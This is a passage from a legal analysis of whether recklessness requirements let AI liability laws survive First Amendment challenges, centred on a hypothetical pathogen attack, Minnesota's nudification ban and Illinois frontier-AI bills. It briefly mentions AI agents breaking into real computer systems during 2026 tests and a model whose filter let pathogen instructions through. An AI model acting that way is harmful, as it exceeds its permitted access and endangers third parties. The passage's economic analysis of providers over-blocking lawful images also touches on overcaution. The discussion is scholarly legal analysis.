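| Communications Decency Act, indecency provisions | Knowledge that minors would receive or could see the material | Yes, in any open forum | Struck down |
| Stolen Valor Act of 2005 | Knowledge that the claim was false | Yes, including harmless boasters | Struck down |
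| California's AB 2839 | Knowledge or recklessness about falsity | Yes, including every parodist | Barred as to the plaintiffs |
| Hawaii's Act 191 | Recklessness in distribution and about the effect on a candidate or voters | Yes, including most campaigners | Struck down |
| Montana's deepfake law | Actual knowledge or negligence about the deepfake, plus intent to injure a reputation or deceive | Yes, including satirical critics | Blocked for the plaintiffs while the case continues |
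| Child pornography law in *Williams* | Belief that the material was child pornography, or intent to make others believe so | Rarely | Upheld |
| Drug paraphernalia ordinance in *Hoffman Estates* | Intent in marketing the items | Rarely | Upheld |

The vagueness ruling in Hawaii is in tension with the last two cases. Recklessness requires that a speaker was aware of a risk, which is a fact about her, like the grandparent's intentions. It also requires that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, which is a jury's judgment that she may not be able to predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii had a point about the second requirement, but its reasoning would threaten many ordinary laws. Under *Counterman* itself, juries must decide whether a speaker disregarded a substantial risk. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt the validity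 of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct.

The worse defect in Act 191 was probably that it named a harm people can easily dispute, damage to a candidate's prospects. People will not disagree about whether several hundred people have died, so a statute about reckless disregard of catastrophic risk should be less vulnerable to this objection. People could still dispute what counts as a "substantial" risk.

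### Information that helps someone commit a crime

Most of the speech laws that courts have upheld because of a mental-state requirement covered speech that government could already restrict, such as obscenity, threats, defamation or offers of illegal material. The requirement protects speakers near the edge of these categories but does not create new ones. The Supreme Court has never recognised a category for recklessly supplying dangerous information, and *Chiles* makes new categories difficult to establish.

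The most obvious existing category of unprotected speech is incitement, which the Court defined in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, claimed at a rally filmed for television that the government was suppressing white people, and warned of possible "revengeance" if it continued. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Court reversed, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The prosecution must therefore prove imminence and likelihood as well as intent.

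The families in the pathogen case would almost certainly lose under this test. The developer did not want anyone to attack, and the attack came four months after the release, though the user may have received his answer closer to the attack. The model did not urge him to do anything, because he had already decided. Even if the engineer's memo conclusively proved recklessness, it would make no difference, because *Brandenburg* requires intent.

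The families would reply that *Brandenburg* is about persuasion, while their complaint is about practical help. They would rely on *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In that case, a hired killer named James Perry murdered three people in Maryland. He had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders.

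Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected it whatever its intentions were. For the purpose of getting that ruling, it conceded that it had intended to attract and assist criminals, that it knew and intended that some would use the book to plan murders, and that it had assisted Perry. The trial judge applied *Brandenburg* and ruled for Paladin, but a federal appeals court reversed. Judge Luttig reasoned that detailed instructions for murder are very different from abstract advocacy, and that someone who intentionally helps a criminal is not immune because the help consists of words. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided the case.

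Under *Rice*, the families would not have to prove imminence, but they would probably still have to prove intent. Luttig wrote that the First Amendment may in some contexts bar liability for merely knowing or foreseeing that people could misuse information. He thought this limit would address the legitimate concerns of publishers with large, general audiences, which AI developers also have.

Luttig also thought a jury could infer Paladin's intent without the concessions, from its marketing of the book and the book's few lawful uses. The same inference might work against a company that trained a model for attackers and advertised it to them. It would be very weak against the developer of a general-purpose model that had built a filter to block such instructions, even if the developer knew the filter did not catch them all.

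Congress has been similarly cautious. A 1999 statute makes it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but recklessness is not enough for a conviction. The teacher must intend the information to be used for a violent federal crime or know that the particular recipient intends to use it for one.

### The standard for a mass attack

If a model's answers count as the developer's speech, which is disputed, the required mental state may depend on the kind of law the families sue under. If they sue under the general rules on aiding a wrongdoer, a court would probably follow *Rice* or a similar approach and require intent, and the developer would win.

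The families could instead ask the court to apply the recklessness standard from *Counterman*. Kagan's points about the limited value of the speech and the defendant's blameworthiness apply at least as well to pathogen instructions as to threats. But she was choosing a mental state for an existing category of unprotected speech, and here a court would first have to recognise a new one.

A new statute about AI models that give dangerous instructions would more likely face strict scrutiny, because it would single out answers for their content. It would still have a better chance of surviving than the deepfake laws. Hawaii and California lost mainly because courts thought that fact-checking, education and existing laws could address the problem, but fact-checking cannot prevent harm from a pathogen. A statute that awards damages only after an attack would also avoid the objection that it punishes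 speech before it has harmed anyone.

The developer would still propose alternatives, such as tighter controls on laboratory supplies. It would also ask why the law does not cover libraries and search engines if they offer similar information, so the parties would argue about how much the model added to what was already public. A recklessness requirement would help the state show that its law was narrow, but it would not resolve these objections.

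*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) suggests that such a law could survive without requiring intent. Federal law forbids people to knowingly give "material support", including expert advice, to foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach one such group how to resolve disputes peacefully. Under demanding scrutiny, the Court upheld the law 6–3 as applied to them, even though they did not want to further any violence. Knowing about the group's designation or its terrorism was enough. However, unlike most AI developers, the plaintiffs knew which group they would be helping, and the law left them free to speak independently of it.

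In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Volokh argued instead that courts should usually protect published information that has lawful uses, even if some readers will use it to commit crimes, but should make an exception for extraordinarily serious harms such as nuclear or biological attacks. The Supreme Court has not adopted this exception. If it did, a statute's survival could depend more on the severity of the harm it covers than on the state of mind it requires.

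## When AI liability is liability for speech

A mental-state requirement can save a law from a First Amendment challenge only if the law burdens speech. The First Amendment does not stop a state from holding a dam's owner strictly liable when the dam bursts, even if the owner did not know it was weak. Whether it stops a state from holding an AI developer strictly liable depends on whether the developer is more like the dam's owner or more like Eleazer Smith, the bookseller in *Smith v. California*.

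Whether AI liability is liability for speech probably depends on what the model or its developer did. A model might tell a user how to grow a pathogen. A model working as an agent, carrying out a task on its own, might break into a hospital's computers along the way. Or a developer might publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and a stranger might use them to prepare an attack. A law about catastrophic risk could cover all three cases, but a court could treat them differently.

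### Harmful answers

The closest precedent for a harmful AI answer is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher and lost. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that strict products liability covers physical things and not the ideas in a book. It reasoned that people would hesitate to share what they know if they had to pay for harmful errors that were not their fault. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no general duty to check its authors' facts. The court added that "the gentle tug of the First Amendment" would have discouraged it from creating such a duty.

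FIRE's argument that a model's words are not a product follows the same reasoning. But the Ninth Circuit also discussed aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It suggested software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be a product.

A chatbot that recommends a poisonous mushroom is much like the encyclopedia. The pathogen case fits less well, because the mushroom hunters complained that the book was wrong, while the pathogen instructions are dangerous because they are accurate. The families would say that the defective part was the filter, which the developer had built to block such answers, and a filter that lets one through does sound like software that failed to do its job. FIRE could reply that a filter only determines which answers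 the model gives, so liability for a bad filter is still liability for words.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words, but Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas expressed in it.

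Conway drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed Conway's rulings. Her main ruling was also provisional, since a better-argued brief might have changed her mind.

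She did accept that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, and this may matter more than whether a chatbot speaks. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor who specialises in the First Amendment, explained why in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The rights at stake in an AI case could belong to the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the result, and the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. Kosseff guesses that courts will eventually consider all three, after quite a few years of litigation. If so, a law that makes developers liable for harmful answers can burden speech even if the developer says nothing itself. For example, if the law leads a model to refuse a biology student's innocent question, she loses information that she had a right to receive.

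A developer that claims a model's answers as its own speech must argue that words nobody at the company has read are the company's expression. This is risky, because the plaintiff may then ask why the developer is not as responsible for those words as any other author. The developer would do better to argue that it expressed itself in training the model, when it chose the data and wrote rules about what the model should refuse. *Moody* gives that argument some support, because the majority thought that social media companies can express themselves through their rules for selecting other people's posts.

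Because so much is unsettled, a legislature that imposes strict liability for harmful answers risks courts disagreeing with Conway's first impression. A mental-state requirement is most likely to affect whether a law is constitutional when the law imposes liability for such answers.

### Break-ins and downloads

An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network produces text, because it works by writing commands. The commands can do damage without anyone reading them. A hacker who types such commands has no First Amendment defence, just as a burglar would have none for opening a voice-operated lock by speaking to it.

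The developer might answer that strict liability for break-ins would make it withdraw or restrict a model that also answers millions of lawful questions. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York had sought a one-year closure of an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The owner objected that the closure would also stop the sale of lawful books. The Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, because the closure was a response to the prostitution and had nothing to do with the books. A general law against computer break-ins likewise has nothing to do with a model's answers.

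A state could therefore probably make developers strictly liable when their agents break into computer systems. Several companies' agents broke into real systems during tests in 2026. Legislators may still prefer to require recklessness, as a matter of fairness or to protect innovation, but they have little First Amendment reason to do so. The First Amendment would matter more if an agent got in by persuasion, for example by e-mailing an employee while posing as the IT department. That e-mail is speech, but it is also fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect.

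Model weights are harder to classify because courts have disagreed for decades about how to treat computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program made a computer do, so the court applied the more lenient test for content-neutral laws.

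*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), an appeals court ruling about files for 3D-printed guns, may be the most relevant to model weights, because the files let strangers make a weapon. Minnesota has cited it twice in defence of its own AI law. In the first brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office wrote that the plaintiff in that case had not *alleged* that its code was expressive enough to trigger First Amendment protection. Two weeks later, the state described the case as one about code that was "not expressive". The first description is narrower, and would let a later publisher seek protection by alleging more about how its code is expressive.

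Weights have a weaker claim to protection than the source code in *Junger*, since almost nobody can learn anything by reading them. Some researchers study weights to find out how models work, so the claim is not hopeless. If a state restricted the publication of weights because attackers can run the model to break into computers, a court would probably follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny. A recklessness requirement would help show that the law does not burden more speech than it needs to, but the law might survive without one.

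The case would be different if the state restricted the weights because the model tells people how to grow pathogens. The harm would then depend on someone reading the answers, and the developer could argue that banning the model suppresses the information it provides. Minnesota is now defending a law that raises almost the same problem for software that generates images.

### Minnesota's ban

HF 1606, which Minnesota enacted in May 2026, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting people use it to "nudify" an image. Nudifying means creating or altering an image of an identifiable person to show an "intimate part" that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the person shown. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each such use, and the person in the image can also sue. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes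 to 1.

Minnesota legislators had good reasons to act. One woman told them that a man she had trusted for more than 20 years had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and used it to make pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. The state summarised her testimony in its main brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The brief also cites an estimate that after a social media site launched an image editor using Grok, the AI tool made by Elon Musk's company xAI, users created about 3 million realistic sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

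Under HF 1606, a provider can be liable even if it did not know about an image, did not suspect that someone might make it, and was not careless about preventing it. The provider's only protection is an exemption for services that require real technical or artistic skill from the user, which covers Photoshop but not a chatbot.

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It already forbids nude or sexualised images of real people without their consent, tries to block them, and has sued users who get around the blocks. It argued that the law treats it exactly like a company that sets out to sell fake nudes. The law would therefore deter even providers that enforce their own rules.

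xAI's other main complaint was about how many pictures the law covers. Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast "of a human being", which apparently includes a man's chest. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, the company offered the example of an AI-generated picture of two politicians, JB Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The law also makes no exception for consent. Brown (2026), in *Minnesota's Nudification Ban Could Punish People Over Parodies and Stripped-Down Selfies*, points out that a provider could be liable for letting a woman generate a picture of herself in a bikini.

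The US Justice Department made similar points in a filing on 18 August, although it took no position on whether the court should block the law. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the department compared HF 1606 with federal laws against the same kind of abuse. Those laws require knowing conduct, exempt matters of public concern, and apply to images of adults only if the adult did not consent. The department gave the example of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also complained about "50 discordant" state approaches to AI, so it was partly defending the administration's policy of limiting state AI laws.

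Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments. He told MPR News that HF 1606 is "basically" a strict-liability law and that its breadth is also a problem, but he thought its most important defect was probably the lack of a consent requirement. He also thought Minnesota had a better case than California had for its election deepfake law, because fake intimate images are much further from political debate.

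### The state's defence

Minnesota first answered that xAI has no speech of its own to defend, because users may be speaking when they make images but a company that supplies the tool is not. The state quoted xAI's complaint, which calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and a "product" and describes its output as images "that users create". The quotations are awkward for xAI, but they don't settle the question. A printing press is also a tool, and a state could not avoid the First Amendment by fining the manufacturer for what customers print.

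The state then argued that xAI cannot rely on its users' rights because its interests conflict with theirs. xAI forbids these images, bans the people who make them, and has taken some to court. This argument is persuasive for users who want fake nudes of a colleague, but much less so for a man who wants to see himself in swimming trunks, because xAI's rules allow images made with consent and HF 1606 does not. A developer that forbids questions about growing pathogens would face the same argument and could give the same reply on behalf of the biology student.

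In challenging HF 1606, xAI avoids the standing problem that its sister company X had with Minnesota's election deepfake law. HF 1606 requires no intent, so any company with a capable image editor has reason to fear liability.

On the merits, Minnesota claimed to be regulating conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature. It borrowed a comparison from a court that had said selling software to defeat copy protection is no more expressive than selling lock picks to people who break into bookshops. But a lock pick only gives the burglar access to books that somebody else wrote, while Grok makes the picture that Minnesota objects to.

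The feature is also hard to define without reference to content. To find out whether a provider has broken the law, an official must look at an image and check whose body it shows and which part. The state replied that a law can require officials to look at speech and still be content-neutral, citing a 2022 ruling about billboards. But in that case the city only needed to know whether a sign advertised something at its own location or somewhere else. The state's position also looks weaker after *Chiles*, in which Colorado argued unsuccessfully that a counsellor's words were conduct.

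Minnesota argued that the law exempts parody because it covers only images realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. That exemption probably covers the sumo wrestlers, but it might not cover a satirical picture that looks like an ordinary photograph until one reads the caption. On consent, the state suggested that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and that a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless politician can use Photoshop. This argument might satisfy a judge who applies intermediate scrutiny, under which the availability of other ways to say the same thing counts in a law's favour. But in making it, the state concedes that the law stops people from making lawful images with the easiest tool available.

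Minnesota's strongest argument was that existing laws are not enough. Most of them apply only after someone has found the image and reported it, and more than half of victims don't know who made it. The state compared relying on these laws to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. It also argued that the harm happens when the image is made, even if only one person ever sees it.

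The state's answer on strict liability took one paragraph and cited no case in which a court had upheld strict liability for speech. The state argued that xAI clearly knew how to find and count illegal uses of Grok because, by its own figures, the company had made more than 70,000 reports to a national child-protection centre in 2026. The state wrote that xAI could not "play the proverbial ostrich" and disclaim responsibility for the natural and probable consequences of its technology.

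That is a good argument that xAI knew what was happening or was wilfully blind to it. But HF 1606 does not require the state to prove either, and it applies equally to a company that has never seen an illegal image on its service. If the evidence against xAI is as strong as Minnesota says, the state could win under a recklessness law, which makes its need for strict liability harder to explain.

### Three orders and no decision on the First Amendment

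Judge Donovan Frank of the federal trial court in Minnesota twice refused to block the law. On 29 July, xAI asked for a temporary restraining order, a form of emergency relief. Frank (2026), in *Order*, denied the request on 31 July because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested it faced no immediate danger.

On 4 September Frank denied a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted until the end of the case. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his finding that the public interest "tips steeply" in favour of the state. He thought xAI had again failed to show that it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. Gizmodo reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would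 address them when he ruled on the state's motion to dismiss.

Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that by then xAI had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and was moderating their image-editing prompts over 10% more. These changes weakened xAI's request because they made it look less in need of urgent help. Under the reasoning of *Smith*, blocking some of those edits could itself be the harm, if the pictures were lawful and a provider refused to make them because it feared a fine. xAI had emphasized its own costs and the users it might lose more than this harm.

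The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* reports that the company appealed the same day to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, and disputed the finding that it had delayed. On 2 October the court barred Minnesota from enforcing the law during the appeal. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

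Courts normally grant this kind of injunction only to a party with a reasonable chance of winning, so the judges presumably saw some merit in xAI's case. They may have been worried about strict liability, but they may equally have been thinking of the bikini pictures or have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The order is not a ruling that HF 1606 is unconstitutional, and neither court had issued one by early December 2026.

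*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) raised the possibility in November that the appeal would settle what state of mind an AI company must have before it is liable. The Eighth Circuit could also avoid that question, for example by deciding only whether xAI waited too long, or by holding that the law is too broad regardless of what the company knew.

### A precedent about violent videos

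If the Eighth Circuit reaches the question, it will have to deal with its own decision in *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992). Missouri had banned shops from renting or selling certain violent videos to people under 17, and required them to keep those videos in a separate area. The court struck the law down because it was not drafted narrowly enough to serve a compelling interest, described the forbidden violence too vaguely, and imposed strict liability. On the last point, the court relied on *Smith* and wrote that any statute that "chills the exercise of First Amendment rights must contain a knowledge element".

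This is unusually favorable to xAI. The sentence refers to "any statute", and Missouri treated a violation as an infraction, which is not a crime under Missouri law. Minnesota therefore can't easily distinguish the decision by pointing out that HF 1606 imposes only civil penalties. The decision also binds Judge Frank and any three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit.

The state's best response is that *Webster* applies only to statutes that chill protected speech, but that response depends on the state's claim that Grok is a tool. The state could also argue that xAI is less like a video shop than like the film producers in *X-Citement Video*, because it built the system that makes the images. The Supreme Court thought those producers were better placed than distributors to check a performer's age. But unlike a film producer, xAI does not meet the people in the photographs its users upload.

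*Webster* also leaves unclear whether legislatures that want to avoid strict liability must require knowledge or may require only recklessness. Read literally, a "knowledge element" excludes recklessness. But the Eighth Circuit was not choosing between the two, since Missouri's law required neither. After *Counterman*, a court would probably accept recklessness here too, at least for intimate images made without consent.

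### Why a careful company would block lawful pictures

HF 1606 could push a provider strongly towards caution. As with the bookshop, the break-even error rate is revenue per item divided by the penalty. If xAI earns 10 cents from each image (an assumed figure) and pays the full $500,000 for each violation, it breaks even at an error rate of 0.10 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 5 million, compared with the bookshop's 1 in 10,000.

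Suppose that users send a provider 10 million editing requests, of which 10,000 ask for images that the law covers. Even a very good filter that catches 99.9% of those would let 10 through. The provider would earn about $1 million and owe up to $5 million. To break even, it would need a filter that misses only 2 of the 10,000.

The provider would probably not shut the whole service down, because it could refuse a broad category of requests at a lower cost. Suppose that 500,000 of the requests, including the 10,000, involve changing a real person's clothes. Refusing them all would cost the provider $50,000 in revenue and remove the risk of a $5 million bill. Users would lose 490,000 pictures that the law does not cover, such as someone trying on a winter coat, so that the provider could avoid producing 10 that it does cover.

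xAI says it kept the service running in Minnesota, switched off one capability and moderated more requests, which is broadly consistent with this. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the additional blocked edits were lawful, and xAI has an interest in making the law look burdensome. The effect is probably milder than the formula suggests, because the $500,000 is a maximum and the state would never find most of the images. If the state found 1 in 100 and courts imposed $50,000 for each one it found, the tolerable error rate would rise to 1 in 5,000.

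Under a recklessness standard, the provider's expected penalty would also depend on *k*, here the chance that a court finds it reckless. If *k* is 1% for a company with a filter that good, the expected penalty for the 10 images falls from $5 million to $50,000. Refusing every request to change someone's clothes would lose the company the same $50,000 in revenue, so it would no longer gain anything by refusing them. By design, *k* would be much higher for a company that had seen its filter fail repeatedly and done nothing.

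### What recklessness would and would not fix

Minnesota could add a recklessness requirement to HF 1606 fairly easily. It would deal with only some of the objections to the law.

| Objection to HF 1606 | Would a recklessness requirement answer it? |
|---|---|
| A provider is liable even if users defeat a good filter | Mostly |
| The law has no knowledge element, contrary to *Webster* | Probably, if recklessness is enough |
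| The definition covers swimwear and shirtless men | No |
| The law covers images of people who consented | No, unless lack of consent becomes an element |
| There is no exception for art, journalism or realistic satire | No |
| The law singles out images for their content | No, though it might help the law survive strict scrutiny |

The remaining objections have the same source as the problem with California's election deepfake law. A company that offers to show customers how they would look in a new bikini knows what kind of images it is making, so it would always have the required mental state. So would a satirist who offers an image generator advertised as making realistic pictures of shirtless politicians.

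Adding a recklessness requirement to HF 1606 would not protect providers who reasonably believed that the person in the photograph had consented. A provider can be reckless only about something the law makes relevant, and consent is irrelevant under HF 1606. Minnesota would first have to make the absence of consent part of the offence before it could require recklessness about it. The Next Web reports that xAI's lawyer proposed something close to this at the hearing on 19 August, suggesting that the law focus on consent and distribution, perhaps with a safe harbour for platforms that act in good faith.

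A law with both changes would be much safer in court, and it would still cover the worst providers. The material legislators received describes apps that advertise with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want". A jury could conclude from such advertising, without internal documents, that the company had disregarded the risk. Recklessness would be harder to prove against a general-purpose provider that forbids these images, blocks most of them and knows roughly how many it misses. Strict liability makes that provider pay for each image it misses, while a recklessness law would require Minnesota to prove that the company knew the remaining risk was substantial and had no good reason to accept it.

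## Recklessness in AI statutes and bills

A recklessness requirement would make Minnesota's nudification law easier for victims' advocates to defend in court. In the best-known proposals about AI disasters, recklessness requirements are instead meant to limit lawsuits against developers.

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published certain safety documents and "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" the harms.

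### The Illinois liability shield

A critical harm was one that a frontier model "caused or materially enabled" and that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

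To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its test results. It could skip these steps if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model differed materially from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety rules or by letting a federal agency test its models.

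SB 3444 covered the pathogen case, in which a biological weapon causes several hundred deaths. Under ordinary tort law, the families could win by proving negligence. But under the bill, a developer that had published its documents would be liable only if it had been at least reckless.

If the attacker had killed or seriously injured 99 people, the bill would not have applied and the families could have sued for negligence. With 100 victims, the bill's liability shield would have applied. The developer's lawyers would therefore have had a reason to argue that the attack killed or seriously injured more people than the families claimed.

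The exception for reckless developers was also loosely worded. The definition of critical harm covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", but a developer lost its protection only if it recklessly *caused* the harm. A developer could argue that its model had merely enabled the attack and that the attacker had caused it, so the protection applied no matter how reckless the developer had been. A judge might well reject this argument because it would leave the exception with almost no use in weapons cases, but the bill's wording allowed it. The bill also did not define "recklessly".

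*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm and still let people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer also testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Quartz (2026).

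In Munis's article, two law professors criticised the bill. Anat Lior said that when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, their state of mind typically does not matter. That is true of activities such as blasting, for which American courts impose strict liability, but it is far from settled whether they would treat AI development the same way. Gabriel Weil's objection does not depend on that question. He called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for very little.

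Limiting liability for disasters has a precedent. In 1957, Congress capped what nuclear operators owe after an accident, but it also requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund that pays victims. SB 3444 took claims away from victims without offering them anything in return.

In May, OpenAI backed away from the bill's safe harbour. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes written testimony in which Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support it. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been "silent" on liability. This account is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The bill did not require developers to publish safety documents or penalise those that failed to. Publication was only a condition of the safe harbour, so without it the transparency rules would have had almost no effect.

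The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists no committee vote. After several deadline extensions, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May. Days later, Cunningham became a co-sponsor of a competing bill, SB 315, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

### Creating liability and limiting immunity

Consider two imaginary statutes:

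- *A developer that recklessly causes a catastrophe is liable for it.*
- *A developer is not liable for a catastrophe unless it caused it recklessly.*

A reckless developer could be liable under either a statute that imposes liability for recklessness or one that grants immunity except for recklessness, but the two treat a merely negligent developer differently. The liability statute gives victims a new claim and, unless the legislature says otherwise, leaves their existing negligence claim in place. The immunity statute removes the negligence claim without creating a new one. Under the immunity statute, families suing a reckless developer would still have to prove every element of an ordinary claim, such as wrongful death, and also overcome the immunity.

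SB 3444, an immunity bill, did not specify who had to prove whether the developer had been reckless. Courts often make a defendant prove that it qualifies for an exemption. If an Illinois court had done so, the developer would have had to show that it had not been reckless. That would have helped the families considerably, but they could not have been sure that a court would take this approach.

The argument that a recklessness requirement helps an AI law survive a First Amendment challenge applies to statutes that impose liability, because they may burden speech. A law that abolishes lawsuits against developers does not burden their speech, so the state does not need a recklessness requirement to defend it.

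A supporter of immunity could reply that negligence suits also chill speech, and that a legislature can stop them without waiting for the courts to do so. After *Counterman*, this argument is somewhat persuasive, at least for suits over a model's answers. But it would justify a narrower bill than SB 3444, which also protected developers whose models acted on their own. If an agent broke into a hospital's network and patients died, the First Amendment would give the state little reason to excuse a negligent developer.

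A single law can also both create a claim for recklessness and make it the only claim that victims may bring. Supporters could truthfully say that such a law makes developers liable for catastrophes, even though it might leave many victims worse off.

### The rival bill and the disclosure laws

Anthropic supported SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had introduced a day before Cunningham's bill. SB 3261 required large developers to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. It also forbade them to use or deploy a frontier model if doing so would pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Only the Illinois attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

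The ban did not depend on what the developer knew. Its standard was close to negligence, because the bill defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk and the ban applied only if that risk was unreasonable. Unlike a damages suit, the ban could have stopped a release before any harm occurred.

SB 3261 applied the words "intentionally or recklessly" to chatbots. It defined a child safety risk as a risk that a chatbot would behave towards a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. This wording sensibly avoids the question of whether a chatbot has intentions. The bill's text only required companies to plan for such injuries, report them and tell the truth about them, although Munis reports that it would have made developers liable for them. Edly-Allen proposed liability in a separate bill, the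 Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which covered defective design and inadequate warnings.

Legislators moved much of SB 3261 into SB 315, which passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0. The governor signed it in July 2026. SB 315 kept the audits but dropped the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* penalizes developers that do not publish the required documents, hire an auditor, report serious incidents or follow their own safety frameworks. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The attorney general does not have to prove any state of mind for most of these violations.

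SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, but it expressly preserves their rights under existing law. The families in the pathogen case could therefore still sue for negligence in Illinois, which SB 3444 would have prevented.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the Illinois law, apart from its audit requirement, as nearly identical in its definitions and enforcement to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws exclude harm from information already publicly available. A legislature creating liability for dangerous answers could copy that exclusion, which would help answer the objection that the law punishes developers for repeating information anyone can find in a library.

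These laws restrict speech most directly when they forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless misstatement is a violation. A California Assembly analysis describes the same exemption in SB 53.

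That is closer to negligence than to the actual-malice standard in *Sullivan*. A state would probably defend it by comparing a company's claims about its own models to advertising, for which Justice Barrett thought the First Amendment requires no particular state of mind. The comparison works well for a false safety claim on a product page, but less well for an executive's essay about whether AI could end civilisation, because the essay also contributes to public debate.

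The Illinois rule on reporting incidents combines knowledge with an objective test. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The developer must actually know the facts, but the duty applies even if it fails to draw the obvious conclusion from them.

### Congress, Texas and an earlier California bill

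The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is another immunity bill. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025 to protect AI developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products to serve clients. A developer that published technical documents about its product and warned professionals about its known weaknesses would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors, except for acts or omissions that amounted to recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill would override contrary state law, but not claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

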